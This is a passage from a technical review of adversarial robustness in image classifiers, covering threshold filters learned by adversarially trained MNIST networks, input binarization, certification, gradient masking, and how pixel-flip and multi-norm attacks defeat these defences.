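The difference between the two copies of the image is 0 for pixels up to 0.3, rises linearly between 0.3 and 0.7, and is 0.4 for pixels from 0.7 upwards. At ε = 0.3, an attacker cannot change the result for a pure black or pure white pixel. A second layer could compute this difference by giving the two copies equal and opposite weights, but the appendix does not show whether the trained networks do so.

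### Why the filters read single pixels

A sup-norm attacker can change the output of a filter that compares neighbouring pixels more than the output of a filter that reads only one. For example, an edge filter with weights +1 and −1 on two adjacent pixels outputs 1 on a clean binary image where a white pixel meets a black one, and 0 where the two pixels match. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can darken the white pixel and brighten the black one, which lowers the output at the edge from 1 to 0.4. The attacker can also raise the output for matching pixels from 0 to 0.3, so the gap between an edge and no edge shrinks from 1 to 0.1. If the filter reads only one pixel, an attacked black pixel is at most 0.3 and an attacked white pixel is at least 0.7, which leaves a gap of 0.4.

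Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a more general result along these lines for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using a training objective closely related to adversarial training. As the number of examples and the width of the network grow and the budget shrinks towards zero, the trained networks approach a classifier that minimizes the ordinary expected loss. If several classifiers minimize it, training favours those with low complexity and a small average ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute slopes with respect to the pixels. For a linear classifier, this norm is ‖w‖₁, and penalizing it is a standard way to push most weights to zero.

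This is probably part of the reason for the one-pixel filters, but the theorem does not cover the MNIST networks directly. It concerns the gradient of the whole network rather than individual filters, and a budget of 0.3 is far from zero. It also assumes that the data have a continuous density that is positive throughout the input region, which nearly binary digits do not have. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) gives a similar explanation for a digit network trained to minimize a provable bound on the loss under attack. That network's first-layer filters were also very sparse, which the paper attributes to an ℓ1 term in the bound.

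### How robust the networks were

The adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly, compared with 99.2% for the standard network. A single-step attack at ε = 0.3 cut the standard network's accuracy to 6.4%. The robust network did far better, though its measured accuracy fell as Mądry and colleagues put more effort into the attack:

| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Accuracy (2017) |
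|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 random starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% |

The threshold filters may be one reason why extra random starts helped. In the example above, the pixel with value 0.2 has zero gradient at its clean value, although the attacker can raise it past the cut-off. PGD needs a random start that puts the pixel past the cut-off to get a useful gradient for it, and only about one start in six does so.

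Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, invited other researchers to attack the network. They published one of the two robust networks and kept the weights of the other secret until October 2017. They then ranked attacks by people with full access to this second network. Their own strongest entry, PGD with 100 steps and 50 random starts, reduced its accuracy to 89.62%. The best later submission, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%, only 162 more errors among the 10,000 test images after nearly four years of new attacks. The challenge stopped taking submissions in May 2022.

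The Square Attack, a January 2020 entry that uses random search and no gradients, reached 88.25%, close to the best gradient-based attacks. Gradient masking therefore seems to explain little of the network's sup-norm robustness. However, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that sup-norm training does mask gradients for other kinds of attack.

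### Just beyond the training budget

Mądry and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network with budgets other than the 0.3 used in training. Its accuracy was the same or higher at smaller budgets but dropped sharply at budgets slightly above 0.3. The accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network declined more smoothly past its own training budget. They suggest that the MNIST network's cut-offs may fit the exact training budget.

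The arithmetic of a single filter makes this plausible. With α = 1, the filter needs a cut-off of at least 0.3 to ignore black pixels attacked with a budget of 0.3. A higher cut-off weakens the response to white pixels. An attacked white pixel of 0.7 gives an output of 0.4 with a cut-off of 0.3, but only 0.3 with a cut-off of 0.4. Training should therefore tend to put the cut-off near 0.3 and not much higher. If the budget then grows to 0.35, the attacker can get an output of 0.05 from every black pixel at once, and about 635 of the 784 pixels in an average digit are black. Photographs have more varied pixel values, so a slightly larger budget brings only a few more pixels within reach of any given cut-off.

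Part of the contrast between the two datasets would exist without any filters. A budget of 0.3 is 60% of the way to the grey-image limit of 0.5, so accuracy on MNIST has to fall from 89.3% to about 10% between those budgets. The CIFAR-10 budget is only 6% of the way to the same limit, so accuracy can decline much more gradually. But the limit does not explain why accuracy on MNIST starts to fall so soon after 0.3, since a hard threshold on exactly binary images would work for any budget below 0.5.

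### Similar filters in other networks

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found the same kind of filter in their own digit network. After sup-norm training, many of its 32 first-layer filters, each with 5 by 5 weights, had only one weight that was not close to zero. The network correctly classified 90.3% of 1,000 test images under sup-norm attacks at ε = 0.3. Maini and colleagues also trained one network against attacks limited by the Euclidean length of the change and another against attacks limited by the sum of the absolute changes. Neither developed these filters, so the filters seem to be a response to the sup-norm in particular.

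*A Study on the Uncertainty of Convolutional Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a weaker version of the pattern in LeNet, an early design for digit recognition. Adversarial training shrank most of the first-layer weights and left a few at least as large as before.

*Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) is the most extensive comparison on photographs. It compares 71 classifiers from a public leaderboard for sup-norm robustness with ordinary networks of the same designs. The classifiers were for CIFAR-10, the similar 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The first layers of the ordinary networks contained the usual variety of filters, while almost all the robust networks had many first-layer filters that add up the red, green and blue values at a single position, with different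 weights.

Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that these filters act as thresholds when a ReLU follows them. As evidence, they show the first-layer outputs of one robust CIFAR-10 network for a picture of a cat, with and without an attack. Some filters removed the attacker's changes from the cat and others from the background. These images come from a single network and do not measure how much the filters contribute to accuracy under attack. The first-layer comparison also leaves out ImageNet, because those networks start with filters larger than the 3 by 3 ones in the study.

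The robust MNIST networks left 29 of their 32 first-layer filters unused. Across all layers, however, the robust photograph networks generally had fewer unused filters than the ordinary photograph networks. Gavrikov and Keuper think that the harder task takes up capacity that would otherwise be idle. One-pixel filters are common in the robust photograph networks too, but these networks are much less robust than the digit networks. The robust CIFAR-10 networks classified only 56.7% of attacked images correctly on average, with a perturbation budget about a tenth of the one used for MNIST.

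### Copying the filters by hand

The filters alone are very unlikely to explain the 89.3% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues built the changes they had observed into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting models on every test image. The appendix describes this attempt in only two sentences and does not give the cut-offs, so other settings might have done better.

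The copy may have failed because the filters protect dark pixels but let through changes to most of the grey and white ones, which number about 140 in an average digit. Ordinary training does not prepare the later layers for these changes, whereas adversarial training changes those layers as well as the filters. The failure is therefore weak evidence about true binarization, which also removes changes to bright pixels.

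It does count against the proposition in *A Study on the Uncertainty of Convolutional Layers in Deep Neural Networks* that a network is robust if most weights in a convolutional layer are near zero and a few are large. Maini and colleagues likewise found no consistent relation between the number of one-pixel filters in a network and its performance. Such filters can even arise without any attacks in training. In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a CIFAR-10 network was trained on images with 90% of their pixels missing, and all its first-layer filters had large weights at the centre. This is probably because neighbouring pixels were usually missing, so combining them was of little use.

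Hand-placed filters help when the rest of the network is adversarially trained. Schmidt and colleagues found this using two fixed filters with cut-offs at ε and 1 − ε.

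## Digit classifiers with thresholds built in

The two fixed filters of Schmidt and colleagues replace the whole first convolutional layer of a small digit network. They turn the image into two copies,

ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε))

and the rest of the network trains on these copies as usual. The filters resemble the ones that adversarially trained networks find for themselves, so the original network could have learned them too. Schmidt and colleagues point out that fixing them only reduces the network's capacity. If the fixed layer helps, it is probably because the network no longer has to discover the filters from data.

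### What the two filters protect

For ε = 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.1 and 0.9. The table shows what the attacker can do to a black, a grey and a white pixel.

| Clean pixel | Range under attack | ReLU(x − 0.1) | ReLU(x − 0.9) | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.8 |

Like the learned filters, these filters protect black pixels but not white ones. If the attacker darkens a white pixel from 1 to 0.9, the first output drops from 0.9 to 0.8 and the second from 0.1 to 0, so both filters pass on the full change.

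The next layer could cancel this change by subtracting the second copy from the first, as the last column shows, but ordinary training on clean images is unlikely to teach it to do so. Subtraction requires opposite weights on the two copies, and training tends to push both weights in the same direction because white pixels are positive in both copies. Therefore, only the background is certain to be safe.

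### Fewer training images

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks with and without the fixed layer on random subsets of MNIST that contained equal numbers of each digit. Each larger subset included all the smaller ones. They trained some networks normally and others adversarially, then tested them all with a 20-step PGD attack at several budgets. The normally trained networks used the filters for ε = 0.1, and the adversarially trained ones used filters matched to their training budget.

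Networks with the filters needed significantly fewer images to reach good robust accuracy. The filters improved robustness at every training budget and training-set size. At ε = 0.1, they brought an ordinary network close to the best robustness then known, without adversarial training. The same kind of layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

This is good evidence that thresholds reduce the number of training examples needed on digits, but it does not directly test the theorem for the Bernoulli model. The theorem assumes a hard threshold and exactly binary data, while the experiment used ReLU filters on nearly binary data. The experiment also found only that the need for extra examples shrinks, not that it disappears. Schmidt and colleagues reported the best test accuracy over several settings at each point, which probably makes all the curves look slightly too good.

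Gradient masking is not much of a concern when the attack's budget equals the ε of the filters. A black pixel then has zero gradient, but the attack could not push it past the cut-off anyway. The results are less certain at larger budgets. With filters for ε = 0.1 and an attack at 0.2, the attacker can push a black pixel past the first cut-off, but only about one random start in four gives PGD a nonzero gradient for that pixel.

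A difference in attack budget may explain why the fixed layer succeeded at ε = 0.1 while Mądry and colleagues' hand-built copies of the learned filters gave no robustness. Those copies came from networks trained for a budget of 0.3. A filter with a cut-off of 0.3 turns a white pixel into 0.7, and an attack at that budget can lower this to 0.4, a loss of 43%. The loss in the first filter of Schmidt and colleagues is only 11% at ε = 0.1. Later layers with ordinary training may well tolerate the smaller loss but not the larger one. The filters probably differed too, since the fixed layer has a second cut-off close to white and Mądry and colleagues give no cut-offs for their copies.

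### Rounding every pixel to black or white

A hard threshold also removes changes to white pixels, so it should do better at ε = 0.3. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before the image reached the network. They used two networks that Mądry and colleagues had already trained, one ordinarily and one adversarially, and tested each as it was and then after further training on the rounded images. They attacked the versions with rounding using 100 steps of BPDA.

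They repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same image format as MNIST but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories. The budget there was only 0.1.

| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.17% | 0.00% | 91.18% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, rounded input | 98.76% | 75.39% | 77.18% | 38.07% |
| Ordinary, rounded input, retrained | 99.09% | 80.91% | 86.44% | 41.41% |
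| Adversarially trained | 98.40% | 92.72% | 86.26% | 71.53% |
| Adversarially trained, rounded input | 98.18% | 97.32% | 82.68% | 66.52% |
| Adversarially trained, rounded input, retrained | 98.49% | 92.89% | 86.18% | 69.99% |

Thresholding the input raised the ordinary digit network's robust accuracy from 0% to 75.39% without retraining, and lowered its clean accuracy by less than half a point. Retraining added more than five points of robust accuracy and recovered most of the lost clean accuracy. The remaining errors come from grey pixels, which mostly lie along the edges of strokes. An attacker can flip them to thicken or thin a stroke and to open or close small gaps.

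The 97.32% for the adversarially trained network is probably too high. Retraining that network against attacks on rounded images should have made it more robust, but its measured accuracy fell to 92.89%. The network's own filters may explain this, because they are flat at 0. Every pixel that rounding turns black therefore has zero gradient inside the network, even with BPDA's smooth substitute for the rounding step, so the attack gets no signal that turning such a pixel white would help. Schott and colleagues also found the same kind of network easy to fool by changing a few pixels completely, which makes near-perfect resistance to pixel flips hard to believe.

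The other robust accuracies may also be a few points too high. Without rounding, the adversarially trained network scored 92.72% against the 100-step attack, but the best later attack on one of Mądry and colleagues' networks reduced its accuracy to 88.00%.

### Clothing instead of digits

Rounding helped much less on clothing images, even though the attacker's perturbation budget was only a third as large. The ordinary network lost 14 points of clean accuracy, so it must have relied on intermediate greys, and its robust accuracy rose only to 38.07%. Retraining recovered much of the clean accuracy but added little robustness. Rounding made the adversarially trained network slightly less robust than it was on the original images.

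Part of the problem is the choice of levels, since black and white may not represent pictures of clothing well. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of choosing a pair of levels from the training images. The first takes the most common pixel value, discards all pixels close to it, and takes the most common value among the rest. The second, called k-medoids, looks for the two pixel values that minimize the total distance from every pixel to the nearer of the two.

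The first method gave almost the same results as plain rounding. With k-medoids, the ordinary network reached 51.53% accuracy under attack after retraining, about ten points more than with plain rounding. The adversarially trained network reached 74.32% after retraining, less than three points above the 71.53% that adversarial training achieved without rounding. On digits, neither method was noticeably better than plain rounding, which is to be expected because most pixels are already close to 0 or 1.

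### Minutes instead of hours

*Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* reports a similar test on MNIST with new networks and more thorough attacks. The paper placed a cut-off of 0.5 in front of the same network design that Mądry and colleagues had used. It then trained one such network on clean images and another on attacked ones. PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts gave these results, with BPDA supplying the gradients for the adversarially trained binarized network:

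| Network | Clean | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, binarized | 98.93% | 74.64% | 64.11% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.04% | 89.72% | 34.88% |
| Adversarially trained, binarized | 99.29% | 91% | 87.13% |

Binarization improved the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about one point at the training budget of 0.3, but by more than 50 points at 0.35. The network's learned cut-offs seem to fit a budget of 0.3. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, accuracy falls more slowly as the budget grows and the attack can push more grey pixels across the cut-off.

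The larger saving was in training time. The paper tested the networks every 300 training steps at ε = 0.3 and recorded how long each took to reach a given robust accuracy:

| Network | Time to 80% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, binarized | 2.9 minutes | not reached |
| Adversarially trained, binarized | 3.6 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Adversarially trained | 96 minutes | 273 minutes |

An ordinary training step took 22 milliseconds, and an adversarial one took 236. This explains some of the advantage of ordinary training with binarization, but not the difference between the two adversarially trained networks, whose steps took about the same time. Judging by the reported times, the binarized network needed roughly 4,800 steps to reach 90%, and the other needed about 69,000. Binarization seems to reduce the training steps needed, just as the fixed filters reduce the training images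 needed, because the network does not have to learn to ignore small changes in the background.

The timings make the ordinary binarized network look somewhat better than it is. The tests during training used PGD without restarts, and with 20 restarts that network scores 74.64% rather than 80%. The adversarial training also required an unusual amount of computation, with 100 attack steps per batch. According to the paper, 40 steps would take about half as long but give a less robust network.

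Even so, binarization saves computation on digits. After a few minutes of ordinary training, a binarized classifier labels about three quarters of the images correctly under these attacks. Reaching 90% still takes adversarial training, but much less than without binarization.

### A wider range of attacks

Schott and colleagues attacked binarized models in more ways than the other two studies did. They counted an image as correctly classified at ε = 0.3 only if every attack on it failed. They also recorded the size of the smallest change that made each model misclassify each image. For each model, the median of these sizes is the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to 50%.

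They made the attacks on binarized models more efficient by adjusting the finished adversarial images. A pixel that flips needs to move only as far as the threshold, and a pixel that does not flip can return to its original value. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an attack raises one pixel from 0.35 to 0.62 and another from 0.1 to 0.38. The first pixel can stop at 0.5, and the second can return to 0.1 because it never reached the threshold. The adjusted image binarizes to the same result, but its largest pixel change is 0.15 instead of 0.28.

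| Model | Clean | ε = 0.3 | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Binarized network | 98.5% | 64% | 0.34 |
| Network of Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 0.34 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 8% | 0.23 |
| Binarized analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 77% | 0.44 |

The binarized network used a cut-off of 0.5 in both training and testing, and had no adversarial training. Its 64% accuracy under attack is well below the 80.91% and 74.64% from the other two studies. The networks were not identical, but this one was tested against a wider range of attacks, which probably explains some of the difference. The most effective single type of attack left 67% of images correctly classified, and combining all the attacks lowered this to 64%. Of the three figures, 64% is the safest estimate of what a threshold achieves on digits without adversarial training.

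These results only partly support the claim by Schott and colleagues that Mądry and colleagues' network is not much better than simple binarization. Both models have a median of 0.34, but at 0.3 the adversarially trained network is 24 points ahead, because its accuracy stays high up to its training budget and then drops steeply.

### Classifying a digit by redrawing it

Analysis by synthesis is the new model that Schott and colleagues proposed. It contains a separate image generator for each digit. Each generator Gc, trained only on images of digit c, turns a short list of numbers z into an image. To classify an image x, the model searches for the z with which each generator best reproduces x. Apart from a constant, the score of digit c is

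max over z: −‖Gc(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − D(z)

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length, σ is a fixed noise level, and D(z) is a penalty for unusual values of z. The model chooses the digit with the highest score. The binarized version rounds x at 0.5 before the search, but only during testing. It also multiplies each digit's score by a learned factor between 0.96 and 1.06, which improves its accuracy.

At ε = 0.3, this model classified 8% of images correctly without rounding and 77% with it, so nearly all of its sup-norm robustness comes from the threshold. It still did better than the binarized network, although the attacker could flip the same pixels in both. One likely reason is that a few flips cannot change any digit's score much. If a generated pixel lies between 0 and 1, flipping the corresponding input pixel changes the squared distance by at most 1, whereas an ordinary network has no similar limit.

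Schott and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have had an unfair advantage, because its search prevents an attacker from computing gradients directly. Their sup-norm attacks on it either estimated gradients numerically, by changing pixels and observing the scores, or reused adversarial images made for another model. They attacked the binarized network with both estimated and directly computed gradients, which provides a partial check on whether estimation weakens an attack. At ε = 0.3, estimated gradients worked at least as well as direct ones in all four attacks that used both. But with estimated gradients, two of those attacks failed on at least half the images, however large the allowed perturbation. The 77% is therefore easier to trust than the median of 0.44.

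At ε = 0.3, the binarized model is 11 points behind Mądry and colleagues' network. Schott and colleagues note that the binarized model would be ahead at ε = 0.35.

The model needs no adversarial training, but classification takes a lot of computation. For each of the ten digits, the search tries 8,000 random values of z and then takes 50 gradient steps from the best one, so classifying one image requires generating more than 80,000 others. The threshold adds almost nothing to this computation.

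### Checking every possible black-and-white image

All the robust accuracies above are upper estimates. Chen and colleagues also computed a lower bound that no attack can break. Their method first lists the levels that each pixel can reach under attack. If c* is the level nearest to a pixel x, another level c stays on the list when

|x − c| < |x − c*| + 2ε

With levels 0 and 1, only pixels within ε of 0.5 can take either level. The method then runs the network on every combination of levels. If the label is always correct, it certifies the image, meaning that it proves robustness at budget ε.

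To keep the number of combinations manageable, Chen and colleagues set a limit of between 25 and 30 such pixels. They left images above the limit unchecked and counted them as not certified. The results for the 10,000 MNIST test images were:

| Budget ε | Pixel limit | Certified | Wrong for some combination | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 30 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
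| 0.15 | 26 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 25 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 25 | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
| 0.30 | 25 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At ε = 0.1, this determines robust accuracy almost exactly. With only two levels, the attacker can produce every combination the method tries, so if any of them is misclassified, a real adversarial example exists. The 2.27% of images in that column are therefore not robust, and robust accuracy on the test set is between 96.43% and 97.73%. The uncertainty comes only from the images over the limit. For new digits from the same source, Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound of about 95%, with 99% confidence.

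They compare their 96.43% with 94.18%, the best certified result they knew of at ε = 0.1, which came from a much more complicated method. The comparison dates from 2018, so it does not show how their method ranks against later ones.

The proof method is simple and works with any network, but an image with 30 grey pixels requires about a billion runs of that network. The certified network seems to be the adversarially trained one, since its clean accuracy of 98.1% matches that network's and not the ordinary network's. If so, the easier proof still depended on full adversarial training.

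At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, 95.67% of the images exceeded the limit on how many pixel combinations could be checked, so the certified share of 4.31% is a poor measure of the network's robustness. Of the 433 images that Chen and colleagues could check, 431 passed, but these had the fewest grey pixels and were probably the easiest to defend. By their count, the median MNIST image has about 47 pixels that an attacker can flip, which gives roughly 140 trillion combinations, about four million times the limit.

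## Attacks that thresholding does not stop

The results for digits so far concern an attacker who may change every pixel, but only slightly. Thresholding works unusually well against this attacker, but far less well against one who may change a few pixels a lot. After binarization, an attacker can alter the classifier's input only by flipping pixels between 0 and 1. How many pixels the attacker can flip depends on the norm that limits the attack.

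### The cost of a flip

Let δ = x′ − x be the change to the image. Besides the sup-norm, three measures of its size are common. The ℓ0 distance counts the changed pixels, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ.

With a cut-off of 0.5, a black pixel of value 0 has to rise by 0.5 to flip, and raising it further achieves nothing. An attacker who flips k black pixels therefore needs a δ with k entries of 0.5 and zeros elsewhere:

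‖δ‖₀ = k

‖δ‖₁ = 0.5k

‖δ‖₂ = √(k × 0.5²) = 0.5√k

‖δ‖∞ = 0.5

White pixels cost a tiny amount more, because they have to end up just below the cut-off.

| Norm | Cost of k flips | Typical MNIST budget | Flips it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sup-norm | 0.5 | 0.3 | none |
| ℓ0 | k | 12 | 12 |
| ℓ1 | 0.5k | 10 | 20 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5√k | 2 | 16 |

Flipping a pure black or white pixel takes a change of 0.5. The sup-norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so a budget below 0.5 allows no flips of pure pixels, while a budget of 0.5 allows any number. In the other norms, a modest budget always allows some flips, and sixteen are enough to draw a line two pixels wide and eight long. By contrast, changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 flips none of the pure pixels, even though the resulting δ has a Euclidean length of 8.4, more than four times the ℓ2 budget in the table.

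Flipping a pixel of value v requires changing it by |v − 0.5|, so grey pixels need smaller changes than black or white ones. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, an attacker could flip 400 pixels of value 0.4, if the image had that many.

Thresholding can let an attack succeed with a smaller perturbation. With thresholding, an attacker can turn a black pixel fully white by changing it by 0.5 instead of 1. An ℓ2 limit of 2 therefore allows 16 such pixels instead of four, and an ℓ1 limit of 10 allows 20 instead of ten. The ℓ0 limit allows the same number either way, because it counts only how many pixels change.

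### Robust in one norm, weak in another

Schott and colleagues attacked the same models in three norms. The table gives the median size of the smallest change that caused an error:

| Model | ℓ0 (pixels) | ℓ2 | Sup-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 9 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Binarized network | 11 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Network of Mądry and colleagues | 4 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 22 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
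| Binarized analysis by synthesis | 36 | 1.3 | 0.44 |

Binarization raises the sup-norm median of both models but lowers their ℓ2 median. The ℓ2 drop is larger for analysis by synthesis, whose accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is 80% without rounding and 39% with it. Robustness probably falls because an attacker can flip a binarized pixel by moving it just past the threshold. The ℓ0 medians rise, perhaps because an ℓ0 attacker can already make any chosen pixel fully black or white, so thresholding makes flips no easier and removes the intermediate greys.

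The network of Mądry and colleagues shows how inaccurate a robustness measurement can be. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* tested it with PGD and reported "quite good accuracy" at ℓ2 budgets as large as 4.5, where the changes might confuse even a person. Schott and colleagues also used the Boundary Attack, a decision-based attack, which needs only the predicted label and no gradients. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The Boundary Attack needed a median change of 1.4, compared with 4.8 for an ℓ2 version of PGD.

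The network is still somewhat more robust in ℓ2 than an ordinary one. At a budget of 1.5, it classified 35% of images correctly under all attacks, against 8% for the ordinary network. It is less robust in ℓ0. When attacks could change 12 pixels, it classified no images correctly, against 19% for the ordinary network. A plausible explanation is that black background pixels never rose above 0.3 during training, so the network's later layers did not learn to discount an isolated bright pixel.

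Gradient-free attacks are not always the strongest. On the binarized network, the Boundary Attack left 84% of images correctly classified at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, but only 3% remained correctly classified under all attacks combined. Most of this drop came from attacks that used estimated gradients or a smooth substitute for the threshold.

### Why PGD missed the ℓ2 attacks

Tramèr and Boneh traced the failure of PGD to the network's learned threshold filters. They read off approximate constants for the three filters in the network that Mądry and colleagues had kept secret for their challenge. Two have a cut-off of 0.3, with slopes of 0.6 and 1.34, and the third has a cut-off of 0.7 and a slope of 0.86.

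A sup-norm attack with a budget of 0.3 cannot push black pixels past these cut-offs. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a few of them well past, but PGD has no gradient to use in choosing which ones. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around individual images and saw sharp steps, with adversarial examples in directions that PGD had not explored.

They then trained their own networks on MNIST, using budgets of 0.3 in the sup-norm, 10 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2. For the gradient-based ℓ1 attack they designed a variant of PGD called SLIDE, which changes a small share of the pixels at each step. Its gradient-free counterpart was the Pointwise Attack of Schott and colleagues, which adds black and white specks until the classifier errs, then removes as many as it can. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images:

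| Trained against | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ2, Boundary | ℓ1, SLIDE | ℓ1, Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0% | 31.0% | 13.0% | 72.1% |
| Sup-norm | 78.1% | 14.0% | 66.9% | 15.0% |
| ℓ1 | 53.0% | 69.7% | 78.6% | 91.6% |
| ℓ2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 70.4% | 89.7% |

Attacks that use gradients normally do more damage than attacks that don't, as in the first row and the last two. Attacks without gradients did more damage to the network trained against sup-norm attacks, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Under all the ℓ2 attacks combined, this network's accuracy was 11.3%, barely above the 8.5% of the network with no adversarial training.

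The sup-norm network also scores better against ℓ2 PGD than the network trained on that attack, at 78.1% compared with 74.7%. The ℓ2 network could thus have done better on its own training measure by learning thresholds. Training instead produced a solution that scores worse on that measure but happens to be much more robust. Adversarial training with PGD can therefore reward gradient masking, even though PGD is a strong attack.

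### Training against three norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training a single network against all three norms. For each training image, they computed one attack per norm and used either all three attacked versions or only the most damaging one. The second method gave slightly better results. These are the accuracies under the worst of all attacks, with and without gradients:

| Trained against | Sup-norm | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Worst of the three |
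|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sup-norm | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Most damaging of the three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

A single network reached 52.4% in the last column. If resisting attacks in one norm never made it harder to resist attacks in another, it could have reached 71.8%, the lowest of the three figures that the specialized networks achieved in their own norms. The paper's introduction attributes the 52.4% to gradient-free attacks, but the detailed results show that it also includes gradient-based ones.

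Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking. The combined network again learned thresholds to resist the sup-norm attacks, and these hid some of its ℓ1 and ℓ2 weaknesses from the attacks used in training. Its accuracy was 75.7% under ℓ2 PGD but 59.7% under the Boundary Attack. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks, or training for provable robustness in several norms, but expect both to take a lot of computation.

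Maini and colleagues, who developed another method of training against several norms, suspected that random restarts would lower such figures further. Tramèr and Boneh, however, describe already using 40 restarts for their PGD and SLIDE attacks on MNIST.

Thresholding also does not stop attacks that move the digit. Shifting an image by a whole pixel and then thresholding it gives the same result as thresholding it and then shifting it. Tramèr and Boneh tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. Their network trained against sup-norm noise classified only 0.2% of images correctly when the attacker could choose between these movements and sup-norm noise. Training on both raised this to 83.8%, but an attacker who combined a smaller movement with weaker noise in the same image reduced it to 62.6%.

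### Why two norms can conflict

Gradient masking is a fault of the training method, so a better method might remove it. Tramèr and Boneh also prove that, for some data, no classifier can resist both sup-norm and ℓ1 attacks.

Their data model has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One coordinate, x₀, equals y with a fixed probability and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates carry much weaker signals. Each is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean yη, where η is a constant divided by √d.

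Suppose d = 10,000, η = 0.03, and x₀ matches the label 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₀ is 95% accurate, and no sup-norm attack with a budget below 1 can change its prediction. But an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can use the whole budget to change x₀ from +1 to −1.

A classifier that adds up the other 10,000 coordinates has the opposite weakness. For class +1, their sum averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so the classifier is right 99.9% of the time. The ℓ1 attacker can lower the sum by only 2, which barely affects accuracy. A sup-norm attacker with a budget of 0.06 can lower it by 600, to an average of −300, which makes the classifier almost always wrong.

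According to Theorem 1 in the paper, this trade-off applies to every classifier. The average of a classifier's robust errors under a sup-norm budget of 2η and an ℓ1 budget of 2 is at least one half, which is no better than always predicting the same class.

The proof uses inputs in which x₀ indicates class +1 and the weak coordinates indicate class −1. Such inputs can come from class +1, after a sup-norm attack has shifted all the weak coordinates by −2η, or from class −1, after an ℓ1 attack has reversed x₀. Both sources produce the same distribution of inputs, so an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same is true with the signs exchanged, so the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 1.

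A threshold protects strong features such as x₀, which are safe from sup-norm attacks but easy to overturn with ℓ1 attacks. The conflict between sup-norm and ℓ1 robustness depends on weak, continuous coordinates, which exactly binary data do not have. In the earlier Bernoulli example, the thresholded one-example classifier has a mean score of 256. Sixteen flips lower the score by at most 32 points and raise the error only from 0.5% to about 1.3%. The classifier resists both kinds of attack because no small group of coordinates has much effect on its score.

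### Scanned words and bank cheques

Some systems receive only black-and-white images, so the natural attack is to flip pixels. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) studied software that reads digits, printed words and cheques. Their basic attack tries flipping each pixel in turn, keeps the flip that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the right answer, and repeats. The attacker needs to see the confidence scores but not the network itself.

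Isolated specks are easy to notice in a black-and-white image, so a refined version called SCAR flips only pixels on the border between black and white areas, where the change looks like a slightly uneven edge. It also saves queries by first trying the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and any pixels that looked promising in the previous round.

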